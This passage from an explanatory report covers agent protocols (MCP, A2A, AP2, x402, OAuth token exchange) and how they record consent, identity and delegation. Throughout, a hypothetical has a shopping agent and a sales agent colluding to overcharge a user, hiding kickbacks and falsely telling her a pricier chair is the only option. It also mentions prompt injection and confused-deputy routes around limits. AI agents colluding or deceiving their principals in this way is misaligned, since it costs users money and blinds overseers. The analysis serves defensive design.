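        "version": "2.1"
      }
    }
  }
}
```

The first line identifies the message format, and the `id` lets the sales agent match the reply to its request. The `method` specifies that the server should run a tool, and `params` gives the tool's name and arguments. The stock system returns two chairs, one at $800 and one at $980. MCP saves the shop the cost of a custom connector between the agent and the stock system, but it doesn't affect which chair the agent offers.

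Everything under `_meta` is there because the new revision made MCP stateless, which means a server can handle each request without remembering earlier ones. Previously, a client first had to complete a handshake in which it sent its version and capabilities, received the server's reply, and confirmed that it was ready. A web server could also issue a session identifier for the client to repeat in later requests. The revision removed both the handshake and the session identifier, according to the changelog from the Model Context Protocol (2026). Each request now includes the client's version and capabilities.

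A client making one call to an unfamiliar server used to send three messages: the opening request, the confirmation and the call. Now it sends only the call. An agent that consults 200 servers once each sends 200 messages instead of 600. Servers probably benefit more. A shop that runs ten copies of its stock server can direct each request to whichever copy is free, because no copy holds a session that the others lack. MCP also used to let either side start an exchange, and Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) describes the change as a move away from this two-way design.

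Some jobs still require a server to connect one call with another. Under the new design, the server issues a reference, and the client returns it as an ordinary argument in a later call. The `quote_id` in the example is one of these references and refers to a quotation that the stock system created earlier. Because the reference is part of the request, a gateway can see the link between the calls. mcp.directory's *MCP 2026-07-28* adds that web requests must now also include the method and the tool's name in their headers, which a company could use to block a forbidden tool without opening the rest of the message.

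The word "stateless" applies only to the protocol. The sales agent can still remember Ana's agent from last week and treat it accordingly, and A2A has tasks and contexts that last for many messages. MCP also had an experimental version of tasks for long jobs, but its maintainers moved them into an optional extension after production use showed that they needed a redesign, according to a post from the Model Context Protocol (2026).

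The new design also doesn't establish whom an agent acts for. It recommends, but doesn't require, that clients identify themselves in each request, and this identification names a piece of software. In the example, the request to the stock server identifies the caller as a furniture sales agent but doesn't show that the call concerns Ana's purchase. This may be for the best, since the server doesn't need information about her.

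Anthropic reports more than 400 million monthly downloads of MCP's software kits, four times the number at the start of 2026. Automated systems often download the same software repeatedly, so the figure doesn't show how many companies use MCP or how often their agents deal with outsiders. It still suggests that a company can now expect many of its partners' developers to know the standard.

### Why companies want opaque agents

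Ana's agent sees the $980 offer but not the stock check that also returned the $800 chair. A2A allows this because opaque execution is one of its guiding principles.

Companies want this opacity partly to protect proprietary logic and intellectual property, according to IBM's *What is A2A protocol (Agent2Agent)?* A sales agent's reasoning might include the shop's wholesale costs and the lowest price it would accept, and any customer who could read it would offer that price. Ana benefits too, because her agent's reasoning contains her limit and perhaps the fact that her old chair broke this morning.

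Opacity also makes companies less dependent on particular suppliers. Company B can replace the model inside its sales agent, or rewrite the agent's tools, without company A having to change anything. The shop can switch from company B to a competitor, and Ana's agent would only need to read the new card. If A2A required agents to share their internal workings, every such change could break the connection, and companies would lose much of the saving from a common standard.

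Opacity can make good and bad conduct look the same from outside. Suppose another customer buys the last $800 chair a minute before Ana's agent arrives. An honest sales agent would offer her the $980 chair, and the A2A messages would match those in the coalition case word for word. An investigator needs the record of the stock check to tell the cases apart, and company A's records of how its agent reached the decision to learn why Ana's agent accepted so quickly.

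An opaque agent is still visible to its own company. Company A can record everything its agent reads, writes and considers, and the shop or company B can do the same for its own agent. But each side holds only half the evidence. The shop has no obvious reason to show its half to Ana, and disclosing everything to every customer would ruin its bargaining position. It would be more practical to keep the agents opaque to each other but let an auditor see both sets of records after a complaint.

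Longer chains spread the evidence across more companies. If the sales agent asks a carrier's agent about delivery, it acts as the client in a second conversation with its own identifiers. MuleSoft, which sells software for connecting business systems, describes such a chain in its documentation. Each broker, an agent that passes work on to others, creates its own context and task identifiers, and the original client never sees those of the second broker. The first broker keeps the table that links the two sets of identifiers. In a chain of five companies, an investigator might need the records of all five to reconstruct one purchase, and a single missing table would prevent them from linking the conversations on either side of it.

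### No required field for the principal

An A2A message has only three required fields: the identifier, the role and the parts. The A2A Project defines a client as something that acts on behalf of a user, but the message format does not require the client to identify that user, its principal. The request around the message also has optional fields. One of these, "tenant", directs the request to the right agent when several share an address and is not meant to identify a customer.

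Published examples can be equally sparse. The sample request in the documentation of Corti, which offers an interface for medical agents, contains a message identifier, the role and one text part, which is a question about a diagnosis code. Customers' actual requests may differ, and the credentials sent with a request may identify the caller. But those credentials could belong to company A rather than to any one of the million shoppers it might serve.

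Somebody who suspects a coalition between the two agents would want to know several things that A2A either makes optional or leaves out.

| What an investigator needs to know | Where A2A has room for it | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Which company provides the sales agent | Provider entry on the Agent Card | Optional |
| For whom the shopping agent acts | General metadata or an extension | No standard field |
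| Which messages form one conversation | Context identifier | Optional for the client, required in the server's messages |
| What the agents told each other | Task history | The server decides which messages to keep |
| Which chairs the sales agent considered | Nowhere | Outside the protocol |

Context identifiers matter because many kinds of collusion depend on repeated dealings. If a client leaves the identifier out of its next request, the server may start a new context. Servers may also let old contexts expire. A hundred conversations between the same two agents could therefore look unrelated to anyone who sorts them by context. Credentials might still reveal the connection if both agents use the same ones each time and somebody records them.

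Leaving out a field for the principal is partly justified. Many requests have no individual behind them, as when a warehouse system orders more packaging. Others involve people with a right to privacy, and a shopper who asks ten shops for a price may not want them all to know her name. However, the field could contain a code instead of a name. Company A could trace the code to Ana if she complained, but the shop could not interpret it.

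A2A's extensions can add such a field without changing the core protocol. Each extension has its own identifier, which the server lists on its Agent Card and the client repeats in its request. If the server marks an extension as required, it must return an error to any client that does not declare support for it. AP2 already uses the extension mechanism for payments. A shop could use a required extension to insist that every visiting agent state whom it acts for, or forward each final offer to its principal before accepting.

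A shop that required the extension on its own would turn away every agent without it, and its competitors would serve those agents instead. If ten shops each wrote their own version, company A would have to support all ten, which would bring back some of the work that A2A removed. A large marketplace or the foundation that hosts A2A has a better chance of making one version common, because developers would need to add it only once.

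An agent can also easily fake a declaration of support. Ana's agent could announce that it forwards every offer to her without doing so, and the shop couldn't tell. The same openness lets agents add features that help a coalition. Two suppliers could define an extension with a private vocabulary for their agents, and its messages would pass every A2A format check even if no principal understood them.

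## How agents pay, and what a payment mandate can limit

Ana's agent has accepted the $980 chair and must now pay for it. The shop wants evidence that Ana allowed the purchase, and a language model's claim that she did is poor evidence. AP2 supplies better evidence in the form of mandates. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* describes version 0.2, which Google released in April 2026. Older articles often use names from the first version, in which an "Intent Mandate" held the user's conditions and a "Cart Mandate" recorded the user's approval of a final basket.

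### The five roles

AP2 divides a purchase among five roles, and one company may play several of them.

| Role | In Ana's purchase | May a language model run it? |
|---|---|---|
| Shopping Agent | Company A's agent, which finds the chair and arranges payment | Yes, normally |
| Merchant | The shop, which sets the price and delivers the chair | Yes |
| Credential Provider | Ana's digital wallet, which releases the means of payment | Yes |
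| Merchant Payment Processor | The firm that handles the shop's payments | Yes |
| Trusted Surface | The screen on which Ana reads and approves the terms | No |

AP2 bars language models from the trusted surface because its designers consider it infeasible to prevent prompt injection, in which somebody hides instructions in text that a model will read. They therefore treat every agent as a possible attacker. If a language model controlled the approval screen, it could show Ana an $800 chair while she signed for one at $980. The other roles may use language models to communicate, but must run their checks in deterministic code, which always gives the same result for the same input. Such code rejects a price of $1,080 under a limit of $1,000, whatever a sales agent says.

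This rule protects Ana from a false display, but not from unwise terms. Her shopping agent drafts the terms, and the trusted surface displays them and collects her approval. If company A rewards its agent for completed deals, the agent may learn to suggest a limit of $1,000 when $850 would do.

AP2 has two ways to sign what Ana approves. In one, an outside issuer has given her a digital credential, and the trusted surface signs with that credential's key. In the other, company A provides the trusted surface and signs with its own key, so the shop and the wallet must trust that company A asked her. The second way is simpler to set up, but the signature is weaker evidence if Ana later says company A never asked her. Company A must also keep its signing key out of the agent's reach.

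### Two mandates for one purchase

A checkout mandate covers what Ana buys, and her agent gives it to the shop. A payment mandate covers how much she pays, to whom and from which card or account. It goes to the services that handle the payment, including her wallet, the shop's payment processor and sometimes the card network. Either mandate can be open, meaning it sets limits for a future purchase, or closed, meaning it authorises one particular transaction.

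The shop signs an order that lists the chair and its price, and both closed mandates include a hash of that signed order, which links them. A hash is a short code that software computes from data, and it changes if anyone alters the data. If the shop raised the price to $1,080 after Ana approved $980, the new order would have a different hash and the checks would fail.

When Ana is present, the purchase goes as follows:

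1. Her agent chooses a chair, and the shop returns a signed order for $980.
2. The agent drafts the two closed mandates and passes them to the trusted surface.
3. The trusted surface shows Ana the order and the payment. She approves them, perhaps with a fingerprint, and it signs both mandates.
4. The agent sends the payment mandate to her wallet, which checks it and releases a payment token. The token stands in for her card number and works only for this purchase.
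5. The agent sends the token and the checkout mandate to the shop, which compares the mandate with its own order and starts the payment.
6. The payment processor checks that the payment mandate matches the order, then processes the payment.
7. The processor signs a payment receipt, and the shop signs a checkout receipt.

Each receipt gives the outcome, the time and a hash of the closed mandate it responds to. If the shop or the payment side refuses a mandate, it must still return a receipt with a code for the reason.

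Ana sees the $980 price before she pays, so she can still refuse. But the screen shows only that order, not the $800 chair. She has to suspect that something cheaper exists and look for it.

### Buying while Ana is away

Suppose instead that Ana has a meeting and wants her agent to buy a chair within the hour. The agent drafts an open checkout mandate and an open payment mandate, and she approves both before she leaves. Slightly simplified, the payment mandate might look like this:

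```json
{
  "vct": "mandate.payment.open.1",
  "constraints": [
    {
      "type": "payment.amount_range",
      "currency": "USD",
      "max": 100000
    },
    {
      "type": "payment.reference",
      "conditional_transaction_id": "<hash of the open checkout mandate>"
    }
  ],
  "cnf": { "jwk": "<the agent's public key>" },
  "iat": 1791360000,
  "exp": 1791363600
}
```

The `max` of 100,000 is in cents, so it means $1,000. The documentation requires a whole number of cents, but the example beside that rule gives a maximum of 100.50. If a developer wrote 1000 for Ana's limit, her agent could spend only $10.

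The `cnf` entry contains the agent's public key. The agent's software holds the matching private key, and nobody can turn the open mandate into a valid closed one without that key, so a thief who copied the mandate couldn't spend Ana's money. The last two lines give the mandate's start and expiry times, which are an hour apart here, as in AP2's own samples. The specification recommends the shortest expiry that lets the agent finish its task, but doesn't require mandates to expire.

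Once the agent has the shop's signed order, it signs the two closed mandates with its own key and presents them with the open ones. The wallet checks that $980 is within the payment limit, and the shop checks its order against the conditions in the checkout mandate. Each must refuse a mandate if its software doesn't recognise one of the conditions. New kinds of conditions are therefore safe to add, since an out-of-date shop can't quietly ignore them, but they will block many purchases until most shops have updated their software.

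Ana's request is hard to put into a mandate. Version 0.2 defines only two conditions for what an agent may buy: a list of permitted shops and a list of permitted items, each with a product identifier. "Good back support" has no identifier, so the agent can either list particular chairs, which requires some shopping before Ana leaves, or omit the list and rely on the price limit. If it lists both of the shop's chairs, the mandate still allows the $980 one. A shop that is unsure whether its product fits the request may require the user to come back and confirm.

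### What the spending limit does for Ana

The $980 purchase passes the $1,000 limit, so the mandate can't detect the coalition, but it does cap what Ana can overpay:

largest overpayment = spending limit − price of the chair she could have had

With a $1,000 limit, the coalition can overcharge Ana by up to $200, and it takes $180 by selling her the $980 chair. With an $850 limit, it can overcharge her by at most $50, because the wallet blocks the $980 purchase. These figures assume that Ana gets a chair at least as good as the $800 one. If the chair collapses or never arrives, she could lose the whole price unless she gets a refund.

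AP2's threat model includes a similar case, in which hidden instructions lead an agent to make a poor purchase. AP2 relies on the mandate's conditions to keep the worst case "strictly bounded". This is a sensible way to deal with coalitions too, because a spending limit limits the loss even if nobody knows why the agent chose badly.

An agent might exceed this limit by using one open mandate twice. The specification forbids this unless a receipt shows that the first attempt failed, and it suggests putting the agent's key behind ordinary software that checks each closed mandate before signing. Wallets, card networks and payment processors may refuse overlapping mandates but don't have to. If company A's software failed and nobody else checked, the agent could buy two $980 chairs on a mandate that Ana thought limited her spending to $1,000.

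A lower limit also makes Ana miss good purchases. Suppose she values any suitable chair at $1,100, and that three times in ten the $800 chair has sold out and the cheapest suitable one costs $900. With a limit of $850, an honest agent then buys nothing, and Ana misses a gain of $200. Her average loss is $60 per search.

The lower limit helps when the agents form a coalition. Suppose the coalition would charge her $980 under the higher limit and $850 under the lower one. The lower limit saves her $130 in the seven cases where a chair is available within it. In the other three, she gets no chair and loses the $120 she would have gained even at $980. The average benefit is 0.7 × $130 − 0.3 × $120 = $55. Since the lower limit costs her $60 with an honest agent and saves her $55 with a dishonest one, it is worthwhile only if more than 52% of her purchases would involve a coalition.

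Ana can do much better if the agent asks her when it reaches the limit. If each question takes $5 worth of her time, the three cases in ten cost her an average of $1.50 instead of $60. AP2 supports this by letting a shop or wallet send an unresolved purchase back to the user for direct approval. But the agents could get round the limit by telling Ana that the $980 chair is the only suitable one and asking her to approve it. If she approves every such request, the lower limit protects her no better than the higher one and takes more of her time.

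### Who sees which mandate

The shop and the payment side each see only part of the purchase. The shop sees which chair Ana's agent bought, and the payment side sees how much it paid and to whom. This protects Ana's privacy, because her card company doesn't need to know what furniture she likes. It also keeps her $1,000 limit out of the checkout mandate, although her agent had already revealed the limit in its first message to the sales agent. A shop that processes its own payments also receives the payment mandate, so it could learn her limit before her next purchase.

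The split makes coalitions harder to find. Ana's wallet has access to both her limit and the final price, so it might detect that company A's agent regularly spends 98% of what its users allow. That would be a useful warning sign, but an honest agent buying for people who set accurate limits would produce the same figures, and the wallet has no data showing that a cheaper chair was available. The shop knows about the cheaper chair but has little reason to complain.

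After a dispute, an investigator can use the hashes to match the two mandates and their receipts. The specification doesn't cover how long companies must keep these records or how the investigator would obtain them. AP2 describes automatic retrieval of the checkout mandate as very useful but leaves it to a later version. Even a complete set of records shows only what Ana approved and what her agent bought, because the mandates don't record the bargaining or the stock check.

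Another gap appears when one shopping agent passes work to another. Suppose Ana's agent hires a specialist furniture agent. Her open mandate contains the first agent's key, so the specialist can't close it. The first agent could sign for whatever the specialist picks, but then the payment record wouldn't show the specialist's involvement, even if the specialist made a bad deal. According to the AP2 specification, the protocol could in principle let one shopping agent delegate a mandate to another, but the current version doesn't cover this. Companies that want this kind of delegation today have to design the handover themselves.

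### Consent in other payment standards

AP2 has several neighbours and competitors, which differ in how much evidence of the principal's consent travels with the payment.

x402 carries the least. Coinbase released it in May 2025 and later contributed it to the Linux Foundation, according to API Evangelist's *x402*. It revives an old web status code, 402, which means "Payment Required". As Cloudflare's *x402* explains, an agent asks for something, such as a data file, and the server replies with a price, the currency it accepts and an address to pay. The agent signs a payment authorisation and repeats its request. The server verifies the payment, settles it on a blockchain and sends the file. The agent needs no account with the seller, which makes x402 convenient for tiny purchases from strangers.

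The signature on an x402 payment shows that whoever controls the wallet's key approved it. If the agent controls the key, the signature doesn't show the seller what the agent's principal wanted. Developers can add that evidence by combining x402 with AP2, whose code samples include a purchase made while the user is absent and settled through x402. IETF's *Payment Auth Scheme* (2026), an Internet-Draft from September, proposes a more general way to request payment with the same status code. It lets each payment method define what the proof contains.

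Verifiable Intent, which Mastercard developed with Google and introduced in March 2026, links the user's identity, her instructions and the agent's action in one tamper-resistant record, according to The Paypers' *Mastercard and Google launch Verifiable Intent*. Each party sees only the parts it needs. Kaushik, chief technology officer of the FIDO Alliance, an industry association for authentication standards, says AP2 standardises how companies define and communicate consent, while Verifiable Intent standardises how they prove it. A bank could use Verifiable Intent to check a purchase made through another protocol.

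OpenAI and Stripe launched their Agentic Commerce Protocol in September 2025, the same month Google announced AP2. At launch, the buyer confirmed a purchase inside the assistant, and the shop received a payment token that worked only for that shop and up to a maximum amount. Visa designed its Trusted Agent Protocol to help shops tell legitimate shopping agents from malicious bots. Approved agents sign their requests so shops can recognise them. Visa also has tokens for agent payments, which PPC Land (2026) describes as a way to avoid showing card numbers to agents.

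| Standard | What travels with the payment | What it shows about Ana's consent |
|---|---|---|
| AP2 | Signed checkout and payment mandates | She approved this order, or limits that cover it |
| Verifiable Intent | A signed record of her identity, instructions and the agent's action | Much the same, in a form that works with other protocols |
| Agentic Commerce Protocol | A token limited to one shop and a maximum amount | The assistant's provider obtained her approval |
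| Trusted Agent Protocol | The agent's signature on its requests to the shop | An approved agent is acting, though its signature alone doesn't prove her limits |
| x402 | A signed payment authorisation | Nothing beyond the approval of whoever holds the wallet's key |

None of these proofs would save Ana $180, because they help mainly against agents that spend without permission or exceed their limits.

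### Paying for a favour

Direct payments also let a coalition of agents divide its gains. Suppose the shop's sales agent wants to reward Ana's agent with $20 for accepting the $980 chair. The sales agent could buy a "customer preference report" from Ana's agent for $20 through x402. The blockchain would record the amount and the two addresses, but not the reason for the payment. The agents could also split the reward into 200 ten-cent payments, which would look like ordinary purchases of data.

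AP2 makes this harder but doesn't prevent it. The sales agent would need a mandate that allows the purchase, and a broad mandate to buy market data might be enough. The shop could stop it with a list of permitted payees, which AP2 already supports. Company A could give its shopping agent a wallet that can send money but not receive it. Company A would lose very little by this, because a shopping agent only needs to spend. A send-only wallet wouldn't work for an agent that both buys and sells, such as one that trades in data.

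The agent may have no use for the $20, so if company A owns the wallet, the company is more likely to benefit from such a side contract. The payment then resembles a hidden commission that a human broker might take from a seller, and the problem lies as much in company A's business model as in its agent's behaviour.

### From Google to the FIDO Alliance

On 28 April 2026, Google released version 0.2 of AP2 and donated it to the FIDO Alliance, which is best known for passkeys, a replacement for passwords. Mastercard contributed Verifiable Intent the same day. The FIDO Alliance (2026) presented both contributions as starting points for common standards on payments by agents. Google said the transfer would keep AP2 independent of any one platform and led by its community.

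Members from Mastercard and Visa chair the group that works on payments, according to Help Net Security's *FIDO Alliance wants to keep AI agents from going rogue* (2026). A separate group on authentication, chaired by members from CVS Health, Google and OpenAI, will define the boundary between what a user does and what her agent does. PPC Land reports that a company needs at least a sponsor-level membership, which costs $30,250 a year, to chair a group. A small consumer organisation could join for $3,250 and contribute to the drafts, but couldn't chair a group.

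The alliance announced no timetable for its drafts, and AP2's documentation still presents version 0.2. The Paypers' *Google donates the Agent Payments Protocol to FIDO Alliance* notes that this is a pre-release version, so details such as the conditions in a mandate may change. A shop also can't count on one standard replacing the rest. PYMNTS's *The Alphabet Soup of Agentic Standards* (2026) expects no single protocol to win, and McConvey's *Ant International, Visa, Mastercard work to make agentic protocols interoperable* (2026) reports that the three companies are working to make theirs compatible.

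The most relevant later draft comes from EMVCo, the technical body for card payment specifications, which invited comments on a framework for agent payments until 30 September 2026. It proposes "Intent Services", through which shops, banks and others could look up and update a record of what a consumer authorised. These are mainly meant for recurring purchases and budgets that cover several transactions, where no single shop knows how much the agent has already spent. If every company checked this record before accepting a payment, they could also catch an agent that tried to buy two chairs on one mandate. EMVCo may later add common ways to identify the agent behind a payment.

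## Identity and permissions: who an agent acts for and what it may do

A mandate covers only the payment. Ana's agent also asks shops for quotes, reads her calendar and arranges a delivery. The companies that receive these requests may want to know who published the agent, which running copy is calling, which principal it acts for, and what that principal has authorised.

Knowing which company publishes an agent doesn't establish which copy is acting or for whom. Company A publishes a single shopping agent but may run thousands of copies at once, each for a different shopper with a different budget. If one copy reads a malicious instruction on a product page, company A needs to stop that copy without cutting off the other shoppers. A shop that gives quotes may care only that company A is reputable, but the company that hosts Ana's calendar needs proof that she allowed the request.

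Each of the usual credentials answers only some of these questions.

| Credential | Who published the agent? | Which copy is calling? | For which principal? | With what authority? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signed Agent Card | Yes, if the reader trusts the signing key | No | No | No |
| Client certificate | Often identifies the company that runs it | Only if each copy has its own key | No | No |
| OAuth access token | Can identify the software | Not usually | Often | Yes, at one server |
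| Delegation credential | Can identify every agent in the chain | Only if tied to a copy's own key | Yes | Yes |

A client certificate contains a name and a public key, and when connecting, the caller proves that it holds the matching private key. An OAuth access token lets software use a service within set limits. A delegation credential identifies the principal and the agents acting for that principal.

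According to A2A's 2025 documentation, a caller's identity belongs in the web connection that carries its messages. An A2A server must check every request against the authentication requirements on its Agent Card, but the card doesn't have to list any. A shop can therefore follow the specification without checking who is calling, which is reasonable for a price enquiry but risky for an order.

### How a shop signs its card

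Ana's agent reads the shop's Agent Card before it has any reason to trust the shop. According to AG2's *Card Signing*, part of the documentation for a toolkit for building agents, someone who tampers with a card could send requests to a different address, remove an authentication requirement, or advertise skills that the real agent lacks. A digital signature lets an agent reading the card detect such changes.

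The shop's software first puts the card into a standard form by leaving out any signatures and certain default values, sorting the field names and removing unnecessary spaces. Without this step, two programs could write the same card differently and get different signatures. The software then signs the result with the shop's private key and adds the signature to the card, along with an identifier for the key and, optionally, a web address for the matching public key. Ana's agent puts the card it received into the same standard form, finds the public key and checks the signature. The check fails if anyone has changed even one character of the shop's address.

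A2A makes signing cards optional and recommends, but doesn't require, that clients verify a signature before trusting a card. In AG2's toolkit, developers have to turn on signing and verification separately.

A valid signature also offers little protection if the key belongs to an impostor. A fake shop could sign its own card and supply the address of its own key, and the check would succeed. Lin (2026), in *A2A Protocol 1.0 at the Gateway*, advises operators to decide in advance which signers they accept and not to follow such addresses blindly. Lin, who writes for the gateway software company API7.ai, also reports that the company's own gateway rewrites the addresses in a card before passing it on. This invalidates the signature, so Lin recommends routing signed cards around the gateway.

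Card signing identifies only the A2A server, which the Agent Card describes. Ana's agent is the client, so it doesn't need a card. The shop learns nothing about her agent from signing its own card, and the signature doesn't cover any request that follows. *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026), from the open-source agent infrastructure project AGNTCY, describes a credential that any agent could hold. This signed "Agent Badge" contains an Agent Card or a similar description, and a company can link it to its existing login system. The badge establishes where an agent comes from, but AGNTCY points out that whether to trust that company is a separate decision.

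In the chair case, the shop's card is genuine and validly signed, and Ana still pays $980. But the card could still reveal a conflict of interest by naming the provider of the shop's sales agent. If company A had also built that agent, Ana might prefer somebody else's agent to bargain for her. A signature stops others from altering the provider's name on the card, but A2A allows the shop to leave the name out.

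### OAuth scopes and MCP's rules after July 2026

OAuth is the system behind the screen where a user chooses whether an app may read her calendar. If she agrees, the app receives an access token instead of her password. The token has a scope, such as `calendar:read`, which limits what the app may do.

MCP uses OAuth too. Suppose Ana's agent wants to read her calendar through an MCP server that it has never contacted before. Dissanayaka (2026), in *The Anatomy of MCP Authorization*, walks through a similar request for a company document. Applied to Ana's calendar, it goes as follows:

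1. The agent sends a request without a token. The calendar server refuses it and returns the address of a file that explains how to get one, often with the scope required.
2. The file identifies the authorization server, which issues tokens for the calendar.
3. The agent identifies itself to the authorization server with a web address where company A describes its software. The two companies don't need to have dealt with each other before.
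4. Ana signs in and approves `calendar:read`. The authorization server sends the agent a one-time code.
5. The agent exchanges the code for a token that works only at this calendar server.
6. The agent attaches the token to every request, and the calendar server checks each time that the token is meant for it and covers the request.

The web address in step 3 identifies company A's software but not the copy that Ana is using. The token does not identify the copy either, because anyone who holds it can use it. *AI Identity* (2026), a survey of standards and gaps, describes a partial remedy in which a vault keeps the real credential and gives the agent only a reference to it. A thief who tricks the agent into revealing the reference cannot use it, and company A can cancel one reference without affecting the rest.

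Tabata (2026), in *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28*, counts six changes to authorization in the July revision and stresses that none of them introduces a new concept. One change is to step 5, where the agent must now check who issued the code before redeeming it, if the authorization server provides that information. Without this check, a client that deals with many authorization servers could mistake one for another and send a code to the wrong one. But Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) only recommends that authorization servers identify themselves in this way, and the client may proceed without the check if a server neither identifies itself nor advertises that it does. The maintainers expect to make this identification mandatory in a later revision.

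These rules apply only to MCP servers that support authorization. Authorization remains optional, so a server that accepts requests from anyone still complies with MCP.

The end of MCP sessions also changes how servers check permissions. *Governance as Infrastructure* (Nwodo and Garg, 2026) explains that some companies used to check a caller once and rely on the result for the rest of the session. Now a server has to establish the caller's authority at every tool call, and one task may involve dozens of calls. Nwodo and Garg warn that if these checks are slow, developers will avoid them by giving the agent a credential that works for everything.

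MCP has a better way to handle an agent that needs more access. If Ana's agent tries to add the delivery to her calendar, the server should refuse and specify the missing scope, such as `calendar:write`. The agent then asks the authorization server for a token with that scope, and Ana may have to approve it. Because the new request should also include the scopes the agent requested earlier, the agent's permissions tend to grow as it works. An agent that starts the day with `calendar:read` may end it with access to Ana's contacts and files too, unless the tokens expire or somebody narrows them.

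Another weakness here, according to Dissanayaka, is that the grant may be valid even if the agent had no good reason to ask for it. The same problem arises with the chair, because a scope such as `orders:create` allows Ana's agent to order the $980 chair as well as the $800 one. Developers can use a more detailed format to limit the actions and resources that a token covers, and an $850 limit there would work as it does in a mandate.

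### Three steps from Ana

Suppose Ana's shopping agent hires a furniture specialist from company C, and the specialist asks a carrier's agent to arrange a delivery time. The carrier's agent contacts Ana's calendar server to check when she will be at home.

Ana's name can easily be lost as her request passes from agent to agent. She has an account with company A, so the shopping agent can identify her. It contacts the specialist with company A's credentials, and the specialist contacts the carrier's agent with company C's. The carrier's agent receives a request from company C, and the A2A message doesn't have to mention Ana or company A. When the carrier's agent reaches the calendar server, it has no proof that Ana agreed to anything.

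One bad solution is for every agent to pass on Ana's token. The calendar's records would then make it look as if Ana had read it herself, and any company in the chain could keep the token and reuse it. MCP forbids its servers to accept or pass on tokens meant for another service. According to Dissanayaka, a server that needs another service must obtain a new credential for it. This prevents the token from spreading but doesn't by itself identify Ana to the next company.

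Another bad solution is to give the carrier's agent a shared credential that gives access to many customers' calendars. It would work for Ana, but the calendar server couldn't tell her delivery from anyone else's. *AI Identity* attributes both problems, impersonation and overly broad keys, to companies using unmodified OAuth for agents.

Token exchange avoids both. Jones (2020), in *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, sets out the standard, also known as RFC 8693. An agent that has received a token takes it to an authorization server and exchanges it for a new token addressed to the next service. The new token can identify the principal and the agent separately. After three steps, the calendar server might receive a token with these contents:

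```json
{
  "iss": "https://login.calendar.example",
  "sub": "ana",
  "aud": "https://calendar.example/mcp",
  "scope": "calendar:free-times",
  "exp": 1791360600,
  "act": {
    "sub": "carrier-agent",
    "act": {
      "sub": "furniture-specialist",
      "act": { "sub": "shopping-agent" }
    }
  }
}
```

The first `sub`, short for subject, identifies Ana as the principal. Each nested `act`, or actor claim, identifies an agent acting for her, from the latest on the outside to the earliest on the inside. The `aud` entry limits the token to her calendar server. If Ana later asks why a carrier read her calendar, the calendar company can trace the request back through the specialist to her shopping agent.

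Token exchange allows this nesting but doesn't require it, so an authorization server could leave out the furniture specialist and still issue a valid token. Even if the token lists the specialist, the standard treats earlier actors as informational only, as an IETF draft explains. The calendar company therefore has no standard way to refuse requests that passed through a company it distrusts.

Several proposals would close this gap. *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) offers six versions of a solution. They differ in whether the chain is declared or cryptographically verified, and in whether the next service can see all of the earlier agents, some of them or only the latest. *SPICE-ACTOR-CHAINS* (IETF, 2026) explicitly applies the same idea to MCP and A2A. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026)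 addresses another inconsistency, that different types of OAuth token have no common way to represent an agent acting for a user or to distinguish types of actor.

These are Internet-Drafts, which anyone may submit and no company has to follow. In April 2026, *AI Identity* found no production-ready standard that lets every service in a long chain trace a request back to the person who started it.

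How easily a chain can be secured depends on who governs its agents. Reid and colleagues distinguish systems where one organisation governs every agent, systems where several organisations share rules, and open environments with no common authority. A bank can issue all the tokens for its own agents and check the whole chain itself. A marketplace could require its sellers to preserve the chain. On the open internet, where Ana's agent meets a new shop and that shop's suppliers, nobody can check the whole chain or require everyone to preserve it. Reid and colleagues list agent identity standards among the missing pieces that other safeguards depend on.

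*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South et al., 2025) proposes extending OpenID Connect to agents, so that a service could verify an agent and the authority a user has delegated to it. OpenID Connect is an addition to OAuth that gives a service a signed token with information about the user. The paper also suggests letting users set rules in one place that would automatically apply to all their agents. Ana could then ban purchases from a shop once instead of telling each assistant separately. The proposal is easier to adopt because it reuses systems that many websites already run, but companies further down the chain would still have to preserve the delegation information.

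### Permissions that only shrink

An agent should not be able to give another agent more authority than it has itself. *OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0* (2025), another proposal to extend OpenID Connect, would make this a firm rule and require services to validate the entire chain. If P₁, P₂ and P₃ are the sets of actions open to the first, second and third agents, the rule is

P₃ ⊆ P₂ ⊆ P₁

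which means that each set must lie within the one before it. Ana's permissions might shrink like this:

| Agent | Calendar | Orders | Valid for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping agent | Read and add entries | Furniture up to $1,000 | One day |
| Furniture specialist | See free times this week | One chair up to $850 | Two hours |
| Carrier's agent | See free times on Thursday | None | Ten minutes |

If the carrier's agent tries to read Friday's appointments or order a second chair, the server refuses. A thief who steals that agent's token can use it for ten minutes to see when Ana is free on Thursday. The specialist can't buy the $980 chair, however persuasive the sales agent is, but the shopping agent still can.

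That last possibility gives a coalition a way around the limits. The specialist could tell the shopping agent that $980 is the best price available and ask it to place the order itself. Security engineers call an agent in this position a confused deputy, because it uses its own authority for somebody who lacks it. In a coalition, the shopping agent may do this knowingly. The order server can check only that the shopping agent stays within its $1,000 limit, so the shopping agent should lose its own authority to order a chair once it has passed the job on.

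The subset rule is also not enough for amounts of money. If the shopping agent hires two specialists and gives each a limit of $850, both limits are below $1,000, but together the specialists can spend $1,700. Something has to subtract the first $850 from the budget, leaving only $150 for the second specialist.

A2A makes these limits hard to enforce between agents. An MCP request names a tool, so a server can check it against a list of permitted tools. An A2A request contains free text and has no field for the skill the caller wants to use, so the furniture specialist has to work out from the message whether the shopping agent wants a quote or an order. AGNTCY, which has an interest in finding such gaps because it develops software to fill them, proposes an extension in which the caller declares the operation, such as "reserve a chair". The declaration could only narrow what the caller may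 do, since otherwise any agent could claim extra powers by declaring them. In August 2026 the extension was still a proposal.

A2A has a standard way for an agent to ask for authority it lacks. If the carrier's agent needs the door code for Ana's building, it can pause its task in a state called "authorization required" and explain what it needs. The specialist can then pause its own task and pass the request to the shopping agent, which pauses too and asks Ana. She can make a much better decision at this point than when she first set up the agent, because she sees one specific request and knows which errand it belongs to.

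However, A2A doesn't require the question to reach Ana. The shopping agent may answer it directly or ask another agent or service. A2A also leaves others to define what an approval covers, how long it lasts and how she can withdraw it. The specification recommends sending the approved credential straight to the agent that needs it, because passing it back along the chain could expose it to every agent on the way.

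### Answerable but not loyal

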